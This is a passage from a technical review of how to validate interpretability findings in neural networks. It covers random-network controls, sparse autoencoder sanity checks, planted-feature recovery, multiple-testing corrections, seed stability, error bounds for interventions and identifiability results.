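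This means that what we can know depends on which interactions are available. The facts don't depend on them, since the filing was magnetised before anybody approached it with a magnet, and a network either uses feature A or does not, whether or not anyone has tried to change it. Joshi and colleagues go a little further and argue that two descriptions which agree under every available interaction are equivalent for our purposes. That is reasonable if our purposes will stay the same, but riskier if we will deploy the model among new users and new kinds of text, because deployment may be the first interaction under which the descriptions disagree.

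A researcher who can only observe cannot tell whether feature A produces the medical advice or the topic causes both A and the advice. Setting A by hand distinguishes these explanations. Suppose that in another network this test shows that A does produce the advice. The researcher may still be unable to tell whether A represents medicine or words such as "patient" and "dose", because ordinary medical prompts contain those words. To find out, the researcher needs prompts about illness that avoid medical vocabulary, and prompts that use the same words about something else, such as a patient fisherman or a dose of bad luck.

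## Tests on networks whose contents are known

When a method indicates that a real language model has a sentiment direction, researchers can't look up whether it does. They can instead test the method on networks whose contents they know. The method should find nothing in a network that contains nothing relevant, and if researchers plant some structure in a network, it should find exactly that structure.

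### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to pass by chance.

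*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) takes its name from this study. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis returns an explanation of a system that has no relevant mechanism. One example is the attribution maps that still outlined a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

The paper demonstrates the problem with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then took the directions along which these averages varied most and checked whether any correlated with sentiment. Several did at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for running many tests, to repeat the salmon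 study's mistake, and they don't expect the correlations to survive that correction.

The comparison with a dead fish is unfair to the random network in one respect, because the network still processes the text. Suppose it gives each word w a fixed random vector e_w of length one. If a review has n words and w occurs n_w times, the average activation is

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w n_w\, e_w.$$

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. A probe with the weights e_brilliant − e_dreadful therefore outputs roughly the number of times "brilliant" appears in the review minus the number of times "dreadful" does, divided by n. This gives a crude sentiment score without any training of the network. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove this kind of effect, because the effect is real, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to something the network had learned.

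### Comparing a probe with random networks

The paper therefore proposes random networks, not guessing, as the standard of comparison. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the trained network and on B copies with random weights. If the probe's accuracy is T on the trained network and T_b on copy b, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

The p-value is small only if the trained network scores better than nearly all of the copies. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a version of the test that takes little compute can reach the 5% level.

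With 100 random copies, this test greatly reduced the apparent success of probes. A sentiment probe trained on 1,000 sentences beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish it from probes on the random copies in any layer, though the later layers showed an upward trend. Part-of-speech probes beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers, and by much smaller margins than they beat a simple baseline.

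In a third experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small open language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. They kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the probe explained much more of the variance in the trained model than in the random copies, so training those layers had added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

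The sentiment result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Averaging over tokens makes the task close to counting words, and a random network does this so well that a trained one has little room to improve on it. The paper suggests adding a task that a linear probe can't solve from the tokens alone. For sentiment, a researcher could use pairs such as "not bad, good" and "not good, bad", which contain the same words but express opposite sentiments.

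The choice of null model also determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising all but the embeddings tests what the later layers added. A partly trained copy would help show when in training the information appeared. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null model. A linear probe can do equally well before and after a rotation, so rotations would not test a probe, but they would be a good test of the claim that single neurons carry the concepts.

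### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random networks can also produce convincing latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for four altered versions of each model:

- one in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each original set of weights;
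- one that kept the trained embeddings but was otherwise randomised in the same way;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector, so that the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The control shows that the scoring procedure can give low scores, but randomizing the weights was not enough to lower them as long as each word kept a consistent vector.

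The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spread its activation over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages that activate it most, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent active only on "film" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

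This partly explains the result, because a label scores well if it predicts activations, however trivial the pattern, and "the word 'nature'" is among the easiest labels to write and check. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already trained a dictionary on a random one-layer model in 2023. They found many latents for single tokens, and others they could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts. In their experiment, the label scores did distinguish the random model from the trained one. Heap and colleagues likewise found relatively low scores for their smallest random models, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

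Another part of the explanation is that the text has structure before any network processes it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. If the layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, and an SAE can search for them as before. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps seemed to make their inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

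In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its rare elements are words, which already have meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

The result from Heap and colleagues is a reason not to treat a high label score as evidence of something the network learned, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A latent labelled "the word 'brilliant'" could come from a network that had learned nothing, but a latent that responds to praise in many different wordings would be harder to explain that way. Researchers should therefore compare such a latent with those of a random network, as well as comparing the two average scores.

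### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained three versions. One froze the decoder directions at their random initial values, and another did the same with the encoder weights, which determine when latents are active. The third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

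They trained all of these on activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each, and ran standard tests on them. In their main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test transfers latent values from one city to another and checks, for example, that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

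If a partly random dictionary passes these tests, passing them isn't good evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features. One reason for the probing result, Korznikov and colleagues suggest, is that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance.

However, calling the restricted SAEs "random" understates how much they learned. The soft-frozen version did best on several of the tests, and its cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a concept's direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which is a very large gain in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. The SAEs with stricter limits did worse. At the higher numbers of active latents, the version with a fixed decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 for editing, and the one with a fixed encoder scored 0.63 at one such setting.

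The label scores depend on when a latent is active, so the fixed-encoder version is the most relevant one. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5). Learning when latents should activate therefore made a large difference to the labels, while learning their exact directions made little. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

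### Planting features and looking for them

Random controls can reveal false alarms, but they can't show what a method misses. For that, researchers need to know which features are there. They usually choose a set of directions, generate artificial activations by adding up a few of them at a time, and train an SAE on the result. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, count a planted direction v_i as recovered if some latent's direction w_m comes close enough to it. With n planted directions, the recovery rate is

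$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{i : \max_m |\cos(w_m, v_i)| \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

One suggestion is to set the threshold τ to the cosine of one third of the smallest angle between any two planted directions, so that a latent can't match two of them at once. If the closest pair is 60 degrees apart, a latent has to come within 20 degrees of a planted direction to match it, and τ is about 0.94.

Recovery can depend heavily on a setting that the researcher has to choose. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K most active latents for each input. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 planted features and a threshold of 0.9. In it, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. Chen and colleagues also tested their own training method, which adjusts how often each latent is active. It recovered every feature when its target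 frequencies covered those of the planted features, and 3.9% when they did not.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) suggests why a larger K can do harm. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 input features, each present 5% of the time, into 8 dimensions. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the rest. Bal then trained three TopK autoencoders, each with 128 latents, on the network's activations for each value of K.

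| Active latents (K) | Share of the 22 features recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.0106 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.0017 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.0006 |
| 13 | 11% | 0.0003 |

As K rose, reconstruction improved but recovery got worse. This is probably because 8 independent directions are enough to describe any point in an 8-dimensional space, so an autoencoder that can use 9 or 13 latents at a time can reconstruct the input well without finding the correct ones. In a real model, where only the reconstruction error is visible, the dictionary with the worst recovery in this table would have seemed the best.

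The figure for K = 13 is not reliable, though. When Bal retrained that autoencoder with stricter control of the arithmetic, it recovered 18 of the 22 features, whereas 11% would be only two or three. Bal also calls the score of 1.00 for K = 4 a precision, but it is the share of planted features that had a matching latent. The autoencoder therefore found all 22 features, but the score doesn't count latents that match nothing, and with 128 latents there could be many.

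Korznikov and colleagues planted far more features, 3,200 in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and of active latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, though all of them explained about 71% of the variance. They found almost exclusively the most common features. If an autoencoder has no latent for a rare concept such as sarcasm, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

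Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only make the problem harder, because the features in their data occur independently and real ones don't. That may not be true, because their data also has unusually many features active at once for its number of dimensions. When k random directions of equal strength are active in d dimensions, their combined interference along any other direction is typically about √(k/d) of one feature's strength. This is 0.45 for 20 features in 100 dimensions and 0.26 for 160 features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma, so we can't infer from the failure rates on planted data whether the rates for Gemma would be higher or lower.

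Good results on planted data are just as hard to generalize to language models, because the researcher generated that data by adding up sparse features along fixed directions. The data therefore meets an SAE's assumptions by design, but a language model's activations may not.

### When a recovered feature does nothing

The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent can point in exactly the right direction yet never activate when the feature is present. Bal therefore also tested each matched latent by intervention. For ablation, Bal set the matched latent to zero on an input that contained only the planted feature. For steering, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent. In both tests, Bal compared the change in the target feature's output with the average change in the other outputs.

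For the autoencoder with K = 4, ablating the matched latent typically changed the target more than 100 times as much as the other outputs. But ablating two of the 22 latents had no effect. Their directions matched the planted ones with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, yet neither latent was ever active in 500 samples that contained its feature.

The network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The matching procedure ignored the sign of the cosine, so it matched both features to the same latent. A latent's activation can't be negative, so this latent was active for feature 1 and inactive for feature 8. Steering it in the negative direction still produced feature 8, so it could be used to control feature 8 but not to detect it.

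Bal concludes that the autoencoder had learned one latent for each such pair. That may be too strong, because the audit tested only the closest match, and another of the 128 latents, slightly less well aligned, may have detected feature 8. The abstract also claims that up to 77% of the features that passed the recovery bar in a degraded autoencoder were inert, which is too strong. That figure is 17 of all 22 closest matches, whether or not they passed the bar. In the later run, 3 of the 18 that passed were inert.

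Bal's first steering test contained a related mistake. It always pushed a latent upwards, even when the latent pointed away from the feature. In a small test model, one latent's main weight on the output was −0.82, and the output could not go below zero. Pushing the latent to +1 gave max(0, −0.82) = 0, so the test showed no effect, although pushing it to −1 gives 0.82. Bal noticed the mistake because the right answer was known in advance. In a language model, the same zero would have looked like evidence that the feature was not causal.

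Bal applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, which has no planted directions to compare with. Bal instead wrote prompts for 83 concepts, estimated a direction for each from the difference between average activations, and lowered the cosine required for a match from 0.90 to 0.50. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was never active on the prompts for its concept. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. In the small network, Bal could trace a shared latent to two features stored in opposite directions, but in GPT-2 the cosines alone can't show whether the fault lies in the dictionary or in the estimated directions.

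## Statistical error and repeatability

A researcher who searches a whole dictionary for latents linked to a concept will find many of them by chance. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 latents and the researcher tests each one for a link with sarcasm, counting it as a hit if its p-value is below 0.05. A latent with no link to sarcasm then has a 5% chance of becoming a hit. Suppose also that 50 latents are truly linked to sarcasm and that the test detects each of these 80% of the time. The researcher should expect

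$$50 \times 0.8 = 40 \text{ true hits} \quad \text{and} \quad 16{,}334 \times 0.05 \approx 817 \text{ false hits},$$

so about 95% of the hits are wrong.

Keeping only the latent most strongly correlated with sarcasm doesn't solve the problem. With 100 texts, even if none of the latents had anything to do with sarcasm, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.4 by chance.

### Correcting for the number of tests

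The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a latent would need a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, which keeps the probability of even one false hit at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among all hits. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

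$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q,$$

and accepts the first k latents. With q = 0.1 and independent tests, at most 10% of the hits should be false on average. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which uses this correction in a study of edits to prompts, describes it as much less conservative than Bonferroni and therefore popular for exploratory work.

The table shows what each rule would do in the search for sarcasm, assuming independent tests with normally distributed statistics.

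| Rule | Original texts | Four times as many texts |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 40 true, 817 false | 50 true, 817 false |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.1 | about 4 true, fewer than 1 false | 49 true, 5 false |
| Bonferroni | 1 or 2 true, almost none false | 41 true, almost none false |

With the original texts, both corrections miss most of the true latents. Collecting more texts recovers them, but the number of false hits stays the same without a correction.

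Bennett and colleagues used their dead salmon study to argue for corrections for multiple comparisons. But these corrections don't remove a link that is real but misleading, such as the one between punctuation and ChatGPT's writing.

Researchers can also easily undercount their tests. Someone who reads a latent's examples and picks the label that fits best has in effect tested every label they considered. A simple remedy is to choose the label using one set of texts and test it on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this with 1,200 text sequences, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to choose and score each latent's concept, and the last 20% to evaluate the result.

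### Knockoffs

Latents in one dictionary are often correlated, which makes it hard to distinguish a latent linked to a concept from one that usually accompanies it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposed to control false discoveries among correlated latents with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy. The copies imitate the correlations among the real latents, but they contain no information about the concept beyond what the real latents contain. A classifier then predicts the concept from the latents and their copies together, and each latent's score is

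$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many scores above t are false hits. The researcher chooses the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

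Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews marked as positive or negative. Only the 512 of its 32,768 latents with the highest average activation were tested. At q = 0.1, 129 of the 512 passed, so at most 11 others can have scored at or below the negative of the threshold.

The method limits false hits but not misses, so it doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the 512 latents represent noise or spurious correlations. A latent linked to sentiment could be missed because the sample was too small or because another latent carried the same information. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading latents, although the method can produce some negative scores by chance.

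The guarantee also requires the copies to imitate the true distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are usually zero. *Auto-Encoding Knockoff Generator for FDR Controlled Variable Selection* (2018) cites a result that, in such cases, the bound on the false discovery rate depends on how far the copies' distribution is from the latents' distribution, so the true rate here could be above 10%.

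As Enkhbayar acknowledges, passing establishes only that a latent has a statistical association, and the method does not label the latent. Guo and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when they selected the 39 latents for their question about Turkey, yet ablating the top-ranked one hardly changed the probability of "Turkish".

### Sets of candidate labels

Chance also affects which label wins when several fit a feature almost equally well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single label with a set of candidates. They start from any method that scores a list of concepts against a neuron's activations on a collection of images and picks the best one. Their procedure, which uses a standard statistical technique called the bootstrap, has three steps:

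1. Draw K new collections from the original one, each of the same size. Drawing is with replacement, so some images appear several times in a new collection and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on each new collection and record the winning concept.
3. Add concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent winner, until together they account for at least t of the K runs.

Yan and colleagues used K = 100 and t = 95. If "cat" won 70 runs, "fox" 20, "dog" 6 and "car" 4, the set would contain "cat", "fox" and "dog".

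They also want to guarantee that the set S contains the right concept, c*, with a certain probability. For this they assume that c* is on the list of concepts, and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other concept's by at least some margin. From the margin and the number of images, they derive a limit p on the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept. If the concepts in S won k(S) runs and c* is not among them, c* can have won at most the remaining K − k(S) runs. Therefore

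$$P(c^* \notin S) \le P\big(c^* \text{ wins at most } K - k(S) \text{ runs}\big),$$

and the right-hand side is small if c* wins most runs.

The proof's weak point is treating the runs as independent trials. The limit p applies to fresh samples of images, but the K collections all come from the same original. If the original contains no foxes, none of the 100 collections will either, and their agreement about the neuron will be misleading. The paper also prints the final formula in two versions, with p and 1 − p exchanged, so the guaranteed percentage is hard to trust. The sets are still useful for measuring how much a label depends on the particular images in the collection.

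The other assumptions could also fail for neuron 4e:55. If "V shape" were not on the list, resampling could not add it to the set, and if "cat" and "car" fitted the neuron equally well, there would be no margin between them.

Yan and colleagues tested the procedure on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with two labelling methods. NetDissect compares a neuron's activations with image regions that people have marked, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text. On average, a neuron's most frequent concept was chosen in 79.2% of the runs with NetDissect and 66.9% with CLIP-Dissect. Covering 90% of the runs took an average of 2.08 concepts with NetDissect and 3.11 with CLIP-Dissect. On another network, ConvNeXt-Base, NetDissect was the less consistent method, with the most frequent concept chosen in only 27.8% of the runs, compared with 53.7% for CLIP-Dissect.

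The same paper also bounds the error in the similarity scores themselves. With 10,000 images and a list of 1,198 concepts, its formula gives 95% confidence that the measured accuracy for every concept is within 2.3 percentage points of the true value. For AUROC, the margin for a concept that appears in 0.1% of the images is 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. Accuracy can be estimated from fewer images, but it is a poor measure for such a rare concept, since a neuron that never fired would be 99.9% accurate.

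### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, so another check is to retrain it from different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed.

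The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them between SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. That is a fairly generous standard, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

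By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older SAE design that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable.

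Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. The average was about 75%, though they compared only decoder directions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The unstable latents were active less often, and fragments of words appeared more often in their labels. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied similar dimensions in every SAE. Each run seems to have divided the same part of activation space in a different way.

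More training text makes latents more repeatable, although it can't remove every ambiguity. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on less text with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a close match in that SAE rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction and probing scores were already near their final level at 5 million tokens, and label scores sometimes fell as training text increased. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual tests even if hardly any of its latents would reappear in a run with more text.

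A latent that reappears under every seed can still have the wrong label. Its recurrence shows that the direction is not an accident of the initial weights, but such accidents are not the main reason to doubt a label. The runs share the same network, text and training objective, so mistakes that come from any of these will recur. If the "coffee" latent that was also active on "coffin" turned up in 96 SAEs, an explainer could label it "coffee" every time. Absorption may also recur, because it comes from the training objective.

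A latent's failure to recur in another SAE does not show that its label is wrong. One of Paulo and Belrose's unshared latents was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865, although the latent's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. Shared latents had better label scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

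### Error bounds for interventions

When a researcher patches or ablates a feature on a few hundred prompts and reports the average effect, the average also has a sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable figures of this kind can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to attach valid bounds to them. The researcher first states which prompts and which interventions the claim is about, then draws at random from both and gives each result a score between 0 and 1. By a theorem known as Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n scores is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

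$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.005, or 738 samples. The result holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

This bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of samples in advance. Someone who checks the average after every 100 samples, and stops when it looks good, has many chances to stop when it looks good only by luck. Asiaee therefore gives other bounds that are valid at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest needs about 4,200 samples for the same margin of 0.05, but another version adapts to the variation in the scores and can need far fewer. Testing many features also gives more chances for a lucky result, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests. Applying the Bonferroni correction to all 16,384 latents would raise the fixed number from 738 samples to 2,679 per latent.

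Asiaee tried the method on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiments tested circuits, sets of components that supposedly carry out a task together. Each test patched a circuit's activations from the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt. A circuit of 13 attention heads restored an average of 97% of the model's preference for the right name. Certifying a score of at least 0.90 took 102 samples with the adaptive bounds and 1,875 with the simple ones.

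The bounds apply only to the interventions the researcher chose. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it, while swapping some of their internal values with those from other images. The two networks gave the same answer about 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures can be accurate because they measure agreement under different interventions.

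The score can also be misleading. In the three-neuron patching example, a patch along the wrong direction pushed the output past the correct value. Asiaee's patching score counts any such overshoot as full recovery, so this patch would get a perfect 1, with a valid error bound. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but does not establish that the score measures the right thing.

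### Variation from choices of analysis

A researcher has to make many decisions before there is any score to put a bound on. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much these decisions affect the conclusion, and in particular whether two auditors documenting the same system under the EU's AI Act would agree. The study used GPT-2 small and the task about Mary and John, and varied seven choices in the search for a circuit:

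- the objective that guides the search;
- the method of ablation;
- the kind of altered prompt;
- the measure of how well a circuit performs;
- the threshold that determines its size;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which decided the sample of prompts.

Every option came from published software, so a competent researcher could defend any of them. Mahale registered the plan before running it. One of the search objectives turned out not to run at all, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 results into a short statement about whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c of the N combinations lead to statement c, the share of pairs that disagree is

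$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from only 41% of the combinations, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28%.

These two statements could both be true, although Mahale considers them contradictory. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a large circuit might lie mostly in early layers while its ten most important connections were in late ones. A fairer comparison leaves size out of the statements and compares only circuits of equal size. In that comparison, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search therefore produced more agreement than random selection, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same answer.

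The measure of performance had the largest influence, but even when Mahale held it fixed, 59% of pairs disagreed. Holding the seed fixed made almost no difference. Repeating an analysis with new seeds is the most convenient check, but in this study it would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

The 73% gives every surviving combination equal weight, but researchers tend to share habits and default settings, so it is not the probability that two real researchers would disagree. One measure of performance also accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations instead of the planned 25%, because the threshold eliminated so many combinations that used other measures.

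The study covers one small model and one task, so it can't show how common such disagreement is elsewhere. Mahale doesn't predict whether larger models, which have more components, would produce more or less of it. In August 2026, Mahale had a registered plan to replicate the study on Pythia-160m but had not yet run the replication. The study also concerns circuits, and labels for single features may be more or less sensitive to such choices. Someone testing the sentiment direction could find out by varying the layer, the collection of reviews, the ablation value and the measure of the model's verdict, then reporting how many combinations support the label.

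## What formal results say an experiment can settle

Collecting more reviews makes an estimate more precise, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same observations. Several mathematical results show when claims about neural networks have this problem, and what a researcher has to assume, or which experiment to add, to get a single answer.

Joshi and colleagues take their vocabulary from statistics. An estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if computed exactly, such as how much more often a model gives favourable verdicts when a researcher raises the sentiment direction's activation from 2 to 8. Hypotheses form an equivalence class when researchers can't use the evidence to tell them apart. An estimand is identifiable up to these classes if it has the same value under every hypothesis in a class and a different value for each class. The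 effect of ablating a direction can therefore be identifiable even when two labels for the direction share a class, because both labels are compatible with that effect.

### Rotated axes

Suppose that the sentiment z₁ and the formality z₂ of a review are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

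which depends only on the distance from the origin. Plotted as points, the reviews form a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by an angle θ:

$$u_1 = z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta, \qquad u_2 = -z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta.$$

The rotation leaves every distance from the origin unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂ and are also independent. After a 45-degree rotation, u₁ is an equal mixture of sentiment and formality. A researcher who knows only that two independent normal variables produced the activations can't tell whether those variables were sentiment and formality or two mixtures of them, no matter how many reviews the data includes.

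Autoencoders have the same problem if they are trained only to reconstruct the activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that we can apply any invertible transformation to the latents and undo it in the decoder without changing the reconstruction error. One autoencoder might have separate latents for speech and music, while another with equally low error mixes the two in every latent.

Sparsity can distinguish the original axes from rotated ones. Suppose sentiment and formality are each exactly zero in 95% of texts, independently of each other. Then 9.5% of texts have exactly one of them and only 0.25% have both, so nearly all the nonzero points lie on the two original axes. A text with a sentiment of 1 and no formality has the coordinates (1, 0) on those axes, but (0.71, −0.71) after a rotation of 45 degrees. The sum of the absolute values is 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated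 ones, so training that penalizes this sum favors the original axes. Training still can't determine their order, sign or scale.

This works only if the concepts occur separately often enough. If every text with sentiment were also informal, the sparsest solution would use one latent for both, much as absorption merges "starts with S" into the latent for "short". Joshi and colleagues cite a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues that guarantees uniqueness when the data vary enough in which concepts occur together. Low reconstruction error is not evidence that the data meet this condition, so researchers have to check it separately.

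Paired data can also restore uniqueness. If two versions of a review differ only in sentiment, the difference between their activations points along the sentiment axis, even when the activations as a whole form a round cloud. A sparse shift autoencoder, which Joshi helped introduce in 2025, learns from the differences between many pairs without labels for which concepts changed in each. The uniqueness guarantee fails for concepts that always change together. If every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, the method can recover only the combination.

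### Pearl's three questions about the sentiment direction

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's scheme to match each claim to the evidence required to support it. The table applies the scheme to the sentiment direction, including the earlier example of the sarcastic "pure joy" review.

| Kind of question | For the sentiment direction | What a "yes" supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Are verdicts favourable more often when the activation is high? | A classifier could predict the verdict from the direction. |
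| Intervention | Do more verdicts become favourable when a researcher sets the activation to 8? | The direction affects verdicts on prompts like those tested. |
| Counterfactual | The model called the paint-dry review favourable when the activation was 8. Would it have called it unfavourable at 2? | The activation made the difference for this review. |

They then make the stronger claim that only counterfactual evidence can determine precisely what a feature means, and that neither a label's success on new text nor an intervention can do so.

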